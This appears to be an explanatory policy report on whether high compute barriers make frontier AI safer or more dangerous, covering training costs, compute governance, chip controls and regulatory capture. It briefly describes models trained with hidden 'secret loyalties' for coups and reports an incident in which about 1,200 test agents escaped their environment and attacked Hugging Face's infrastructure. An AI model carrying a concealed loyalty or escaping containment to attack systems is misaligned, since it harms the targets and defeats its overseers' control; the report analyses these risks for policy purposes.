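# Whether High Compute Barriers to Frontier AI Make It Safer or More Dangerous

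## What the compute barrier is and how it could bear on safety

Only a small number of companies build the most capable AI models, largely because of the cost. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Researchers call this computing power *compute*, and the *compute barrier* is the cost and difficulty of getting enough of it to build a model that rivals the best. Researchers, officials and the companies themselves disagree about whether a high barrier makes AI safer. A government knows whom to inspect when there are few developers. But those companies also hold a great deal of power, and they have taken enormous sums from investors who expect a return.

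### Compute, training and inference

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does well on its training data. *Inference* means running the trained model to answer a query or perform a task. Both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, which developers count in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single operation. Some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a *compute threshold*, a set number of FLOP used in training.

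Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, use a formula that turns operations into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait, and utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves. The estimate assumes Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. It also assumes 15–35% utilisation for the main phase of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations, a round number used for illustration, would take a single chip almost 13,000 years and a hundred thousand chips about 47 days. Across the full range of those assumptions, the run would cost between $120 million and $560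 million.

The hundred thousand chips cannot work separately. Each training step changes the parameters, and the chips need the new values before they can start the next step, so they constantly exchange results over fast dedicated links. A frontier developer therefore needs a *cluster*, a mass of chips wired together. The same number of chips scattered across ordinary offices would be of little use. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, puts the links at 9–13% of the cost of developing a leading model. Inference depends less on these links, because different customers' queries are independent and can run on different machines in different places.

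Compute used for inference also affects capability, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers have improved their models over the past year, partly by letting them use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. The gains were largest in mathematics, software engineering and science. A developer that could pay for training but had no chips left for inference would lose some of that benefit.

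Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). In May 2026 the company was training its model Grok 5 at a second site, Colossus II, according to SpaceX's filing for a stock-market listing, quoted in Willison (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site, with roughly three times the capacity of Colossus 1, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

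### The price of one run and the price of staying at the frontier

Public estimates put the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The 2024 study found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. It also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected frontier developers to spend close to a billion on a single run in 2024. The public estimates are well below that. He may have been counting more than the final run, or Epoch's database may be missing the most expensive runs, since developers seldom disclose what they spend.

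A newcomer with half a billion dollars for one run would still be a long way from the frontier, because the final run, which produces the released model, comes at the end of a long and costly search. Before it, a developer runs experiments at several scales, generates synthetic data, tries out ideas that fail and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the pattern was similar. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent over a year and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent. The exact shares deserve little weight, since they cover only three companies and have wide error bars,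 but all three companies spent most of the money finding out what to train.

A follower can skip part of that search by concentrating on ideas that leaders have already shown to work. It can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this on a large scale with Anthropic's model Claude. The compute barrier is therefore much lower for copying what the leaders could do some months ago than for matching them today. The cost of copying also falls each year as *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises.

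Serving customers takes another large share of the chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute into three uses: research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers. All three draw on the same stock. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The split varies by company and year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Because the stock is shared, chip time spent on safety research can't be used to earn money or advance the next model.

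Together, these uses cost far more per year than any single run. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic paid $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it paid in the first half of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

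The compute barrier also keeps rising because other developers keep buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A developer whose purchases stayed flat would quickly fall behind.

### Where the money and the chips come from

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to its prospectus, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its stock-market listing in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, bringing the total to around $220 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the company closed the first $11 billion of a further round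 in November at that valuation. It had first sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, but cut back when AI shares fell. In July 2026 The Economist advised other countries against state-backed efforts to catch up with the American frontier, arguing that any attempt would not be credible if it spent much less than these two companies had raised.

Capital raised is a poor measure of the barrier because it includes money a company hasn't spent and leaves out money it has committed to spend. Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it had used less than $10 billion of investors' money to reach the frontier. Revenue had paid for much of its other spending. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, counted around $450 billion in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. thezvi puts all its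 compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Other firms also borrow on a frontier developer's behalf. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic build-out. In the largest part, a company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments go to the lenders. The chip supplier Broadcom promises to cover most of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part, which would also be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier growth. That conclusion applies to a company with Anthropic's sales and suppliers. A newcomer would need a similar guarantee from a supplier or would have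 to pay considerably more to borrow.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. Those three are the chief *hyperscalers*, or very large cloud firms. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that hyperscalers' capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion this year without meeting full demand. Even a developer with enough money therefore has to find a provider with capacity to sell, and that provider may be a competitor. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

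### How many developers are at the frontier

Because this report is about the compute barrier, it defines a *frontier developer* as one of the organisations that use the most compute to build general-purpose models at or near the best available. By Epoch AI's estimates, five organisations, all American, met this definition in December 2025. The estimates measure compute in multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

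| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million such chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. The order of the top two is uncertain because nobody outside Google knows exactly what share of its chips goes to DeepMind.

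Chinese developers are near the frontier but behind it on compute. Epoch AI refers to six leading Chinese firms, which together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the best known. Several of them publish *open weights*, parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, and these models trail the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber skills. No developer outside the United States and China is in the same class. The Economist calls France's Mistral Europe's best model maker but puts American and Chinese models ahead of everyone else's.

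By that measure, five developers are at the frontier and about six more are within reach of it. Other criteria give different counts. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top three scores that Epoch AI reported on its index of model capability in September 2026. Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, so twelve is a fair count of the companies that see themselves as working on frontier risks. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, which leaves room for a sixth or seventh large developer if one could pay for the chips and persuade their owners to part with them.

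### Three meanings of safety

People who argue about the barrier often have different harms in mind. One is accident and loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions and, at the extreme, humans cannot regain control. Another is misuse by outsiders, such as criminals who use a model to break into computer systems or make a weapon. The third is abuse of power by a company or government that holds the technology. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. Their first two categories largely match the first two harms here, but their report has no separate chapter on abuse by the holder.

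The barrier's effect on the risk of losing control depends largely on whether it changes the speed of development. *Racing* means developing faster, or with less safety work, than one would choose without rivals, and *pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances. In Gan's model, slower development is not automatically safer. Some risk accumulates each month a capable model is in use, so slower research adds to it. Other risk comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, so slower research does not by itself change it. Slower research does give safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, so the benefit depends on what developers do with that time.

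The risk of misuse depends on the lower of the barrier's two heights, the cost of matching an existing model, because a criminal group can do harm with a copy of last year's best model. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards cover only people who use the companies' own products. That includes most of the people who might want such a capable model, as long as building or copying one stays expensive. Once it becomes cheap, people can avoid the safeguards by getting a model elsewhere.

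The risk of abuse of power depends on the cost of keeping up with the leading developers, because that cost determines whether anyone else can offer an alternative. The Economist expects America and China to restrict access to their models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, asked what would happen to a country that America cut off: "Are your factories going to still run?" A country would have little leverage if it had no other supplier to turn to.

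A barrier can therefore reduce one harm and worsen another. If a leading developer published its model's weights, it would have less power over customers and governments, but anyone with enough chips to run the model could remove its safeguards.

There are three competing views on high compute barriers. The first is that they make AI safer, because governments can watch and regulate a few large developers more easily than many, and a few can more easily agree to slow down. The second is that they make AI more dangerous, because they concentrate power and protect the *incumbents*, the developers already at the frontier, from anyone who might do better. The third is that the developers training the largest models should face strict oversight, while everyone else should get wider access to compute and to the models themselves.

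## The case that high barriers make AI safer

People who think a high compute barrier makes AI safer argue that a government that wants to influence how AI develops needs something it can find and control. Most of what goes into a model is information, and anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can make another. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and a frontier developer needs an enormous number of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper's summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), calls readers' suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy".

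Sastry and colleagues argue that governing AI through compute works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when the chips have to sit in a large data centre. They don't argue that training ought to be expensive, but these conditions also account for most of the high barrier. On this view, a high barrier makes AI safer only if governments use the opportunity it gives them.

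Rules on the use of finished models would not be enough, partly because running a frontier model is much easier to hide than training one. One copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, so a thief could run a stolen model where no regulator would notice. A model could also do harm inside the company that built it, before any release.

### Four properties of compute

Large-scale training is detectable because it needs so much electricity, cooling and floor space. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting storage, cooling and the network. Colossus 1 is easy to find, but a site a hundredth of its size may not be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before it is no longer detectable. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs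 cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

A regulator can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by finding the building. Most data centres also run ordinary cloud services, so the regulator would need reports from the owner or some way to monitor the work.

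Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can cut off its network connection or its power. A chip busy with one user's work is also unavailable to anyone else. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with RSA, an encryption method that the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Compute is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. By Denain and Wu's formula, 10,000 H800 chips at 25% utilisation would need about fifteen months to perform 10^26 operations. An inspector who found no more chips than that could be fairly confident that nobody had completed such a run there in the past six months. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field.

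Finally, chips come from a *concentrated supply chain*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear industry, where each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

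Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input to AI "high" on any of them. These ratings are their own judgement, but later evidence on chip ownership mostly supports them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips are comparable to H100s, that is still more computing power than SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. They are probably not all hidden in one place, since Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

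### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for these properties. The closest to existing practice is *visibility*, or knowing who can build advanced AI and what they are doing. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. Governments could go further with an international registry in which chip makers and sellers log every transfer, or with know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. Visibility could also calm rival countries. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for a larger American missile programme, and secret data centres could have a similar effect.

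*Allocation* means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. A government could subsidise chips for work on cyberdefence, so that defences are ready before the attacks come. It could also try to slow the whole field. In one version, a government or group of governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them at a rate it chose. Every six months it would review progress on safety, and if AI was advancing too quickly, it might fill only half of each order. This would control the pace of AI directly, but the paper identifies major drawbacks: chip prices would rise, the stockpile would lose value as newer chips appeared, and a few officials would control how fast AI advanced.

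*Enforcement* can be as simple as refusing to supply chips to someone who breaks the rules. Other methods would build the rules into the chips. A chip might exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, which would prevent anyone from joining thousands of them into a training cluster. It might need a digital licence that a regulator renews, and slow down or stop if the licence expired. Or several parties might have to sign electronically before a very large training run could start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

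This kind of enforcement was called highly speculative in 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliance among mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". For now, the practical part of the case depends on reporting, inspection and control over who gets chips.

### Why fewer developers might mean less risk

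AI is easier to regulate when there are few developers. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Each can do only one or two frontier training runs a year, so a regulator would have time to assess the risks before training, test the model as it developed and decide whether to allow its release. The companies can also afford to comply, because compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development.

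High barriers would also leave thieves fewer places to attack. Someone who steals a model gets past the barrier without paying for training. The research organisation RAND grades AI developers' security from one to five. According to Belfield, no company in September 2024 had reached level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Having fewer weakly defended sites helps, but it does not make the remaining ones more secure. Sastry and colleagues suggest that each extra frontier developer may bring large upfront safety and security risks, but also that developers working in parallel may find better protections sooner and share some of them.

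With fewer developers, fewer people can make a dangerous decision alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that acting alone can be a problem even when everyone means well. Suppose several developers each judge whether a model is safe to release, and any one of them can release it. Their estimates will differ. The most optimistic developer is the most likely to release the model, and may be optimistic only because of a mistake. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them seriously overestimates the model's safety.

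A simple calculation gives a sense of the effect. Let *p* be the chance that any one developer makes a reckless release over some period, and *n* the number of developers. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and therefore:

chance of at least one reckless release = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of a reckless release, the chance of at least one is about 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. The 5% is only an illustration, and independence is a poor assumption because developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same research and may rely on the same safety tests. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a test they all use has a serious flaw, and that each developer's chance of a reckless release is 32% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at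 least one reckless release rises more slowly as developers are added.

| Number of developers | Independent decisions | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% |
| 11 | 43% | 28% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Five developers are at the frontier by compute, and adding the six leading Chinese firms makes eleven. The smaller group is safer in both columns, although a shared flaw reduces its advantage.

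Developers may also learn from each other's mistakes. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the same formula for the chance that at least one of several AI subsystems causes a disaster, but rejects it as unrealistic. One reason is that people who catch a failed attempt will watch similar systems more closely. A near miss at one AI company could likewise make the others more careful, if they hear about it and the first accident is small enough to recover from.

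The calculation also assumes that all developers are equally cautious. Suppose instead that eighteen of the twenty each have a 2% chance of a reckless release and the other two each have a 32% chance. The combined risk is about 6% if a barrier leaves three cautious developers, but about 55% if it leaves both reckless ones and one cautious one. In this example, the risk depends far more on which developers remain than on the fall in their number from twenty to three.

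A compute barrier selects developers for access to capital, not for caution, and investors may prefer a company that moves fast. Even so, having fewer developers can lower the total risk if those that remain are only somewhat more reckless. For three developers to be as dangerous as twenty that each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, each of the three would need a chance of about 29%. The argument would fail if pressure to repay investors, or a close race among a few rivals, made the remaining developers about six times as likely to cause a disaster.

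The argument also weakens over time. If each developer's 5% chance is annual, three developers have a 54% chance of at least one reckless release within five years. Having few developers slows the build-up of risk, but only lower risk at each developer stops it from growing, so the argument still depends on the regulator.

Reducing the number of people who can act alone can also prevent people from doing good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their proposed norm of discouraging unilateral action. This objection is stronger when others could reverse a mistaken release than when the release would let a dangerous model spread permanently.

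### Access to chips in exchange for oversight

If having a small number of developers is useful because a regulator can oversee them, developers and countries need a reason to accept oversight. Belfield proposes using access to scarce chips as that reason. Within a country, only companies that accepted oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. They would have to notify the government before training, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and allow independent tests.

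His international version follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries may not export nuclear material to states that do not accept inspections. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether countries enforced them. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the standards. A country that later complied could start buying again. The chip registry supporting the agreement could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Future chips might prove their location by answering a coded signal, since a chip moved far away would take slightly longer to reply.

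Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date quickly. A country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long, so it has to keep buying. But a refusal to sell would take effect slowly, because chips already delivered would keep working. A country that cared only about last year's capabilities could hold out for some time.

US export controls already put conditions on access to chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a rule that tied market access to verifiable compliance as a sign that officials are willing to make such deals. But the government withdrew the rule in May 2025, so a country asked to accept permanent inspections would have reason to wonder whether the next American administration would keep its side of the deal.

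*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further than Belfield's plan, which leaves small users alone. It would require monitoring of any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and would move chips into monitored facilities. That threshold would cover equipment a university department might own. Existing chips would be hard to find because a cluster of that size gives almost no outward sign, so a government would depend on honest declarations, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten do expect tracking of newly made chips to work, even at low thresholds.

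China complicates all of these plans. Belfield says his agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, and he accepts that the agreement could look hostile. He argues that his plan would give China a way to regain access, which current export controls do not. But if China stayed outside, so would the six leading Chinese developers, and the agreement would cover only the companies that governments friendly to the United States can already reach.

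### Erosion and abuse

Advocates of compute governance accept that it may become less effective as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Sastry and colleagues note that developers may also learn to spread training across many small sites. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips and countries a reason to build their own supply chains.

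They answer that the frontier also advances, as long as extra compute brings better results. This is more convincing if the main danger comes from the world's most capable model than if it comes from misuse of older models, for which they recommend using the delay to build defences. Belfield says his own proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped working or if algorithms or distributed training improved greatly.

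Sastry and colleagues take the potential for abuse just as seriously. A government that monitors compute could expose private information or trade secrets, and a hacker could use a remote off-switch to shut down other people's chips. Large companies might capture the regulator and use its rules against competitors. Sastry and colleagues would therefore limit controls to the chips in large AI data centres, which made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also want yearly reviews and legal safeguards, including protection for whistleblowers.

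Belfield doubts that the companies able to clear the compute barrier can be left to develop frontier AI on their own. He compares private, national and allied projects to build advanced AI and ranks private ones last for safety, security and legitimacy, partly because competition and shareholders push them to release quickly. He ranks an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies first for safety and last for feasibility. Sastry and colleagues discuss a broader international project that would put much of frontier development in one institution. They warn that, in the worst case, it could make it easier for an oppressive government to monopolise the technology.

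## The case that high barriers make AI more dangerous

People who think a high compute barrier makes AI more dangerous worry that an oppressive government or an AI company could monopolise the technology. They argue that a small group could use the leading systems to take power, and that incumbents could shape the rules to keep rivals out. They also argue that safety research suffers when few organisations can do it, and that a state can take over five companies more easily than a whole industry. These arguments are largely separate, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

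### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do all that work, the people in charge would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

The paper describes three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave normally until an army or a government depended on them. A few people could also have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

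The compute barrier matters most when one group has sole use of the most capable AI. If several developers have systems of similar ability, someone plotting a coup at one of them faces opponents with equally good tools. Secret loyalties are also easier to hide when few outsiders have the skill to find them, as Hadshar and Davidson note in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). But every additional developer is another place where someone could plant a secret loyalty. More developers probably mean more people who could attempt a coup and a lower chance that any one attempt works. At the end of 2025, compute estimates for the top three developers overlapped, so none had an obvious lead in chips. One company could still pull ahead quickly if its AI became good at improving itself.

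Howard (2023) raises a similar worry about regulation in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a white paper that called for safety standards on the development of advanced models. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse, so a company that has to guarantee safety can offer the public only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. Its own staff keep access to the full model, which they can study, retrain and use to build the next one faster. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the people with full access could become more powerful than any state.

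Howard expects everyone else to fight for that access. Some would steal a model or bribe someone for it, and others would seek jobs at the companies or at the agencies that regulate them. He thought large companies could also train their own for about $100 million. Few organisations can still do this, given what the leaders now spend on compute. If Howard is right about the gap in power, the rising barrier has widened it and left theft and infiltration as the main ways to gain access.

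Howard would rather have open models, so that defenders have the same tools as attackers, and rules on dangerous uses of AI instead of on its development. He argues that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. An incident in July 2026 makes the distinction between use and development hard to rely on. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 of them escaped the test environment and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of them ran on an internal research model. Howard could say that testing is a kind of use, but a rule that covered only products on sale would have missed the incident.

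Open models also close only part of the power gap. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei argued that open weights "simply shift the concentration somewhat" towards whoever has the most chips. He has a commercial reason to think so, but the point is sound. Someone who downloads a model may be able to run a few copies, while a company with a million chips can run an enormous number. A group that wanted to replace an army or a civil service with AI would need to run that many.

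The best reply to the coup argument is that many safeguards against a coup work with any number of developers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties, shared access to powerful capabilities for several independent bodies, and government purchases of military AI from more than one supplier. Forethought suggests that a leading developer could be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. But somebody has to keep enforcing these safeguards, possibly against the most powerful organisation in the country. Competition between developers needs less enforcement, because a company that hoards its best systems loses customers.

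### Rules that protect incumbents

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies get their regulator to serve their interests. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking it. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, eliminating start-ups and open-source models. Sacks himself considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

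Critics repeated the charge in September 2026, after Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a company could profit from such proposals. Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. A company that has already accepted a burden gains when the state imposes it on everyone else, which economists call "raising rivals' costs".

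The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that frontier developers could also profit from a joint slowdown. They spend so much partly because their rivals do, so slowing down together would let them all spend less without any of them falling behind. The article compares this to American railway companies that lobbied for published rates, which stopped members of their cartel from secretly undercutting one another. The comparison has some legal basis, since Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises companies on pacing agreements, warns that a court could treat one as competitors agreeing to restrict output. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted the antitrust exemption because it might strengthen the largest firms.

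Saving money is a more plausible motive for some companies than for others. The American Conservative cites OpenAI's growing losses, but Anthropic made the proposal. When Kahn wrote in August, Anthropic had reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter.

Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, takes a milder view. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he accepts that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held" but doesn't want governments to let them form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because the companies called for pacing as cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business. The timing is consistent with both, since the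 attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months before the essay. Amodei had also asked the Senate for testing and auditing of AI models as early as 2023.

A company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule would bind than why the company supports it. Amodei bases his defence on this, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. By his account, SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and he would limit the pace of only the very best models while others catch up. Such a limit would not protect a cartel's members for long, because their challengers would be free to catch up.

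The exemptions help start-ups far from the frontier but do less for a company about to challenge the leaders, which would probably cross the threshold just as it became a serious rival. For such a company, though, compliance would be a small part of the cost, as Belfield says it is for the biggest developers. As the compute barrier rises, the cost of compliance matters less to any company that can clear it. Kahn similarly thinks regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated. His other example, San Francisco's 3,000 heavily regulated restaurants, is less helpful because a restaurant is cheap to open.

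A regulator's power to refuse permission is a bigger problem, and a size threshold doesn't solve it. Howard warned that a licensing board would decide who could build a model as good as the leaders', which would make the board a target for capture. In November 2026 Amodei published principles for AI legislation that include such a power. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says they would let the government block a model's release, or even its training, if it judged the risk unacceptable. A regulator could use that power to stop a reckless newcomer or to protect a well-connected incumbent. Amodei argues that fair procedures spread power more than they concentrate it, and compares them to courts, which he says protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. That is true of good courts, but an AI regulator would need similar independence from the companies and from the politicians who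 appoint it.

### Fewer people working on safety

Competitors have reasons to find fault with each other. Forethought suggests that rival developers may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. It calls these "races to the top". A barrier that removes most competitors also removes people who have the skill to spot a dangerous mistake and a reason to point it out.

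Researchers outside the companies face a different obstacle, which is limited access to the models. Howard asks whether people would feel safer if the world's best experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons could work with full models, or if only a few employees of a for-profit company could. A researcher who can only query a model can't inspect its weights or change them to see what happens, and few universities could afford to train a frontier model to study.

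Outsiders can still do useful work if a developer gives them access. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks groups like these have the greatest concentration of expertise outside the developers, and says many people would have felt much worse about an ill-equipped intelligence agency investigating. But the investigators depended on access to OpenAI's systems. When the compute barrier is high, outsiders can study the most capable closed models only if the developer permits it or a law requires access.

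Having few developers also makes more people depend on each model. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and flaws in different models are independent. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that a flaw affects everyone. If five models each serve a fifth of users, the chance that at least one has a flaw rises to 23%, but the chance that flaws affect more than half of users falls to about 0.1%. The average share of users with a flawed model is 5% either way.

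Whether one model or five is safer depends on the kind of harm. If a single flawed model could escape control and cause a catastrophe by itself, having fewer models is safer, which is the argument for having fewer developers. But five models are much safer than one if the danger is that banks, hospitals and power companies all fail on the same day, although any flaws the models shared would reduce this benefit.

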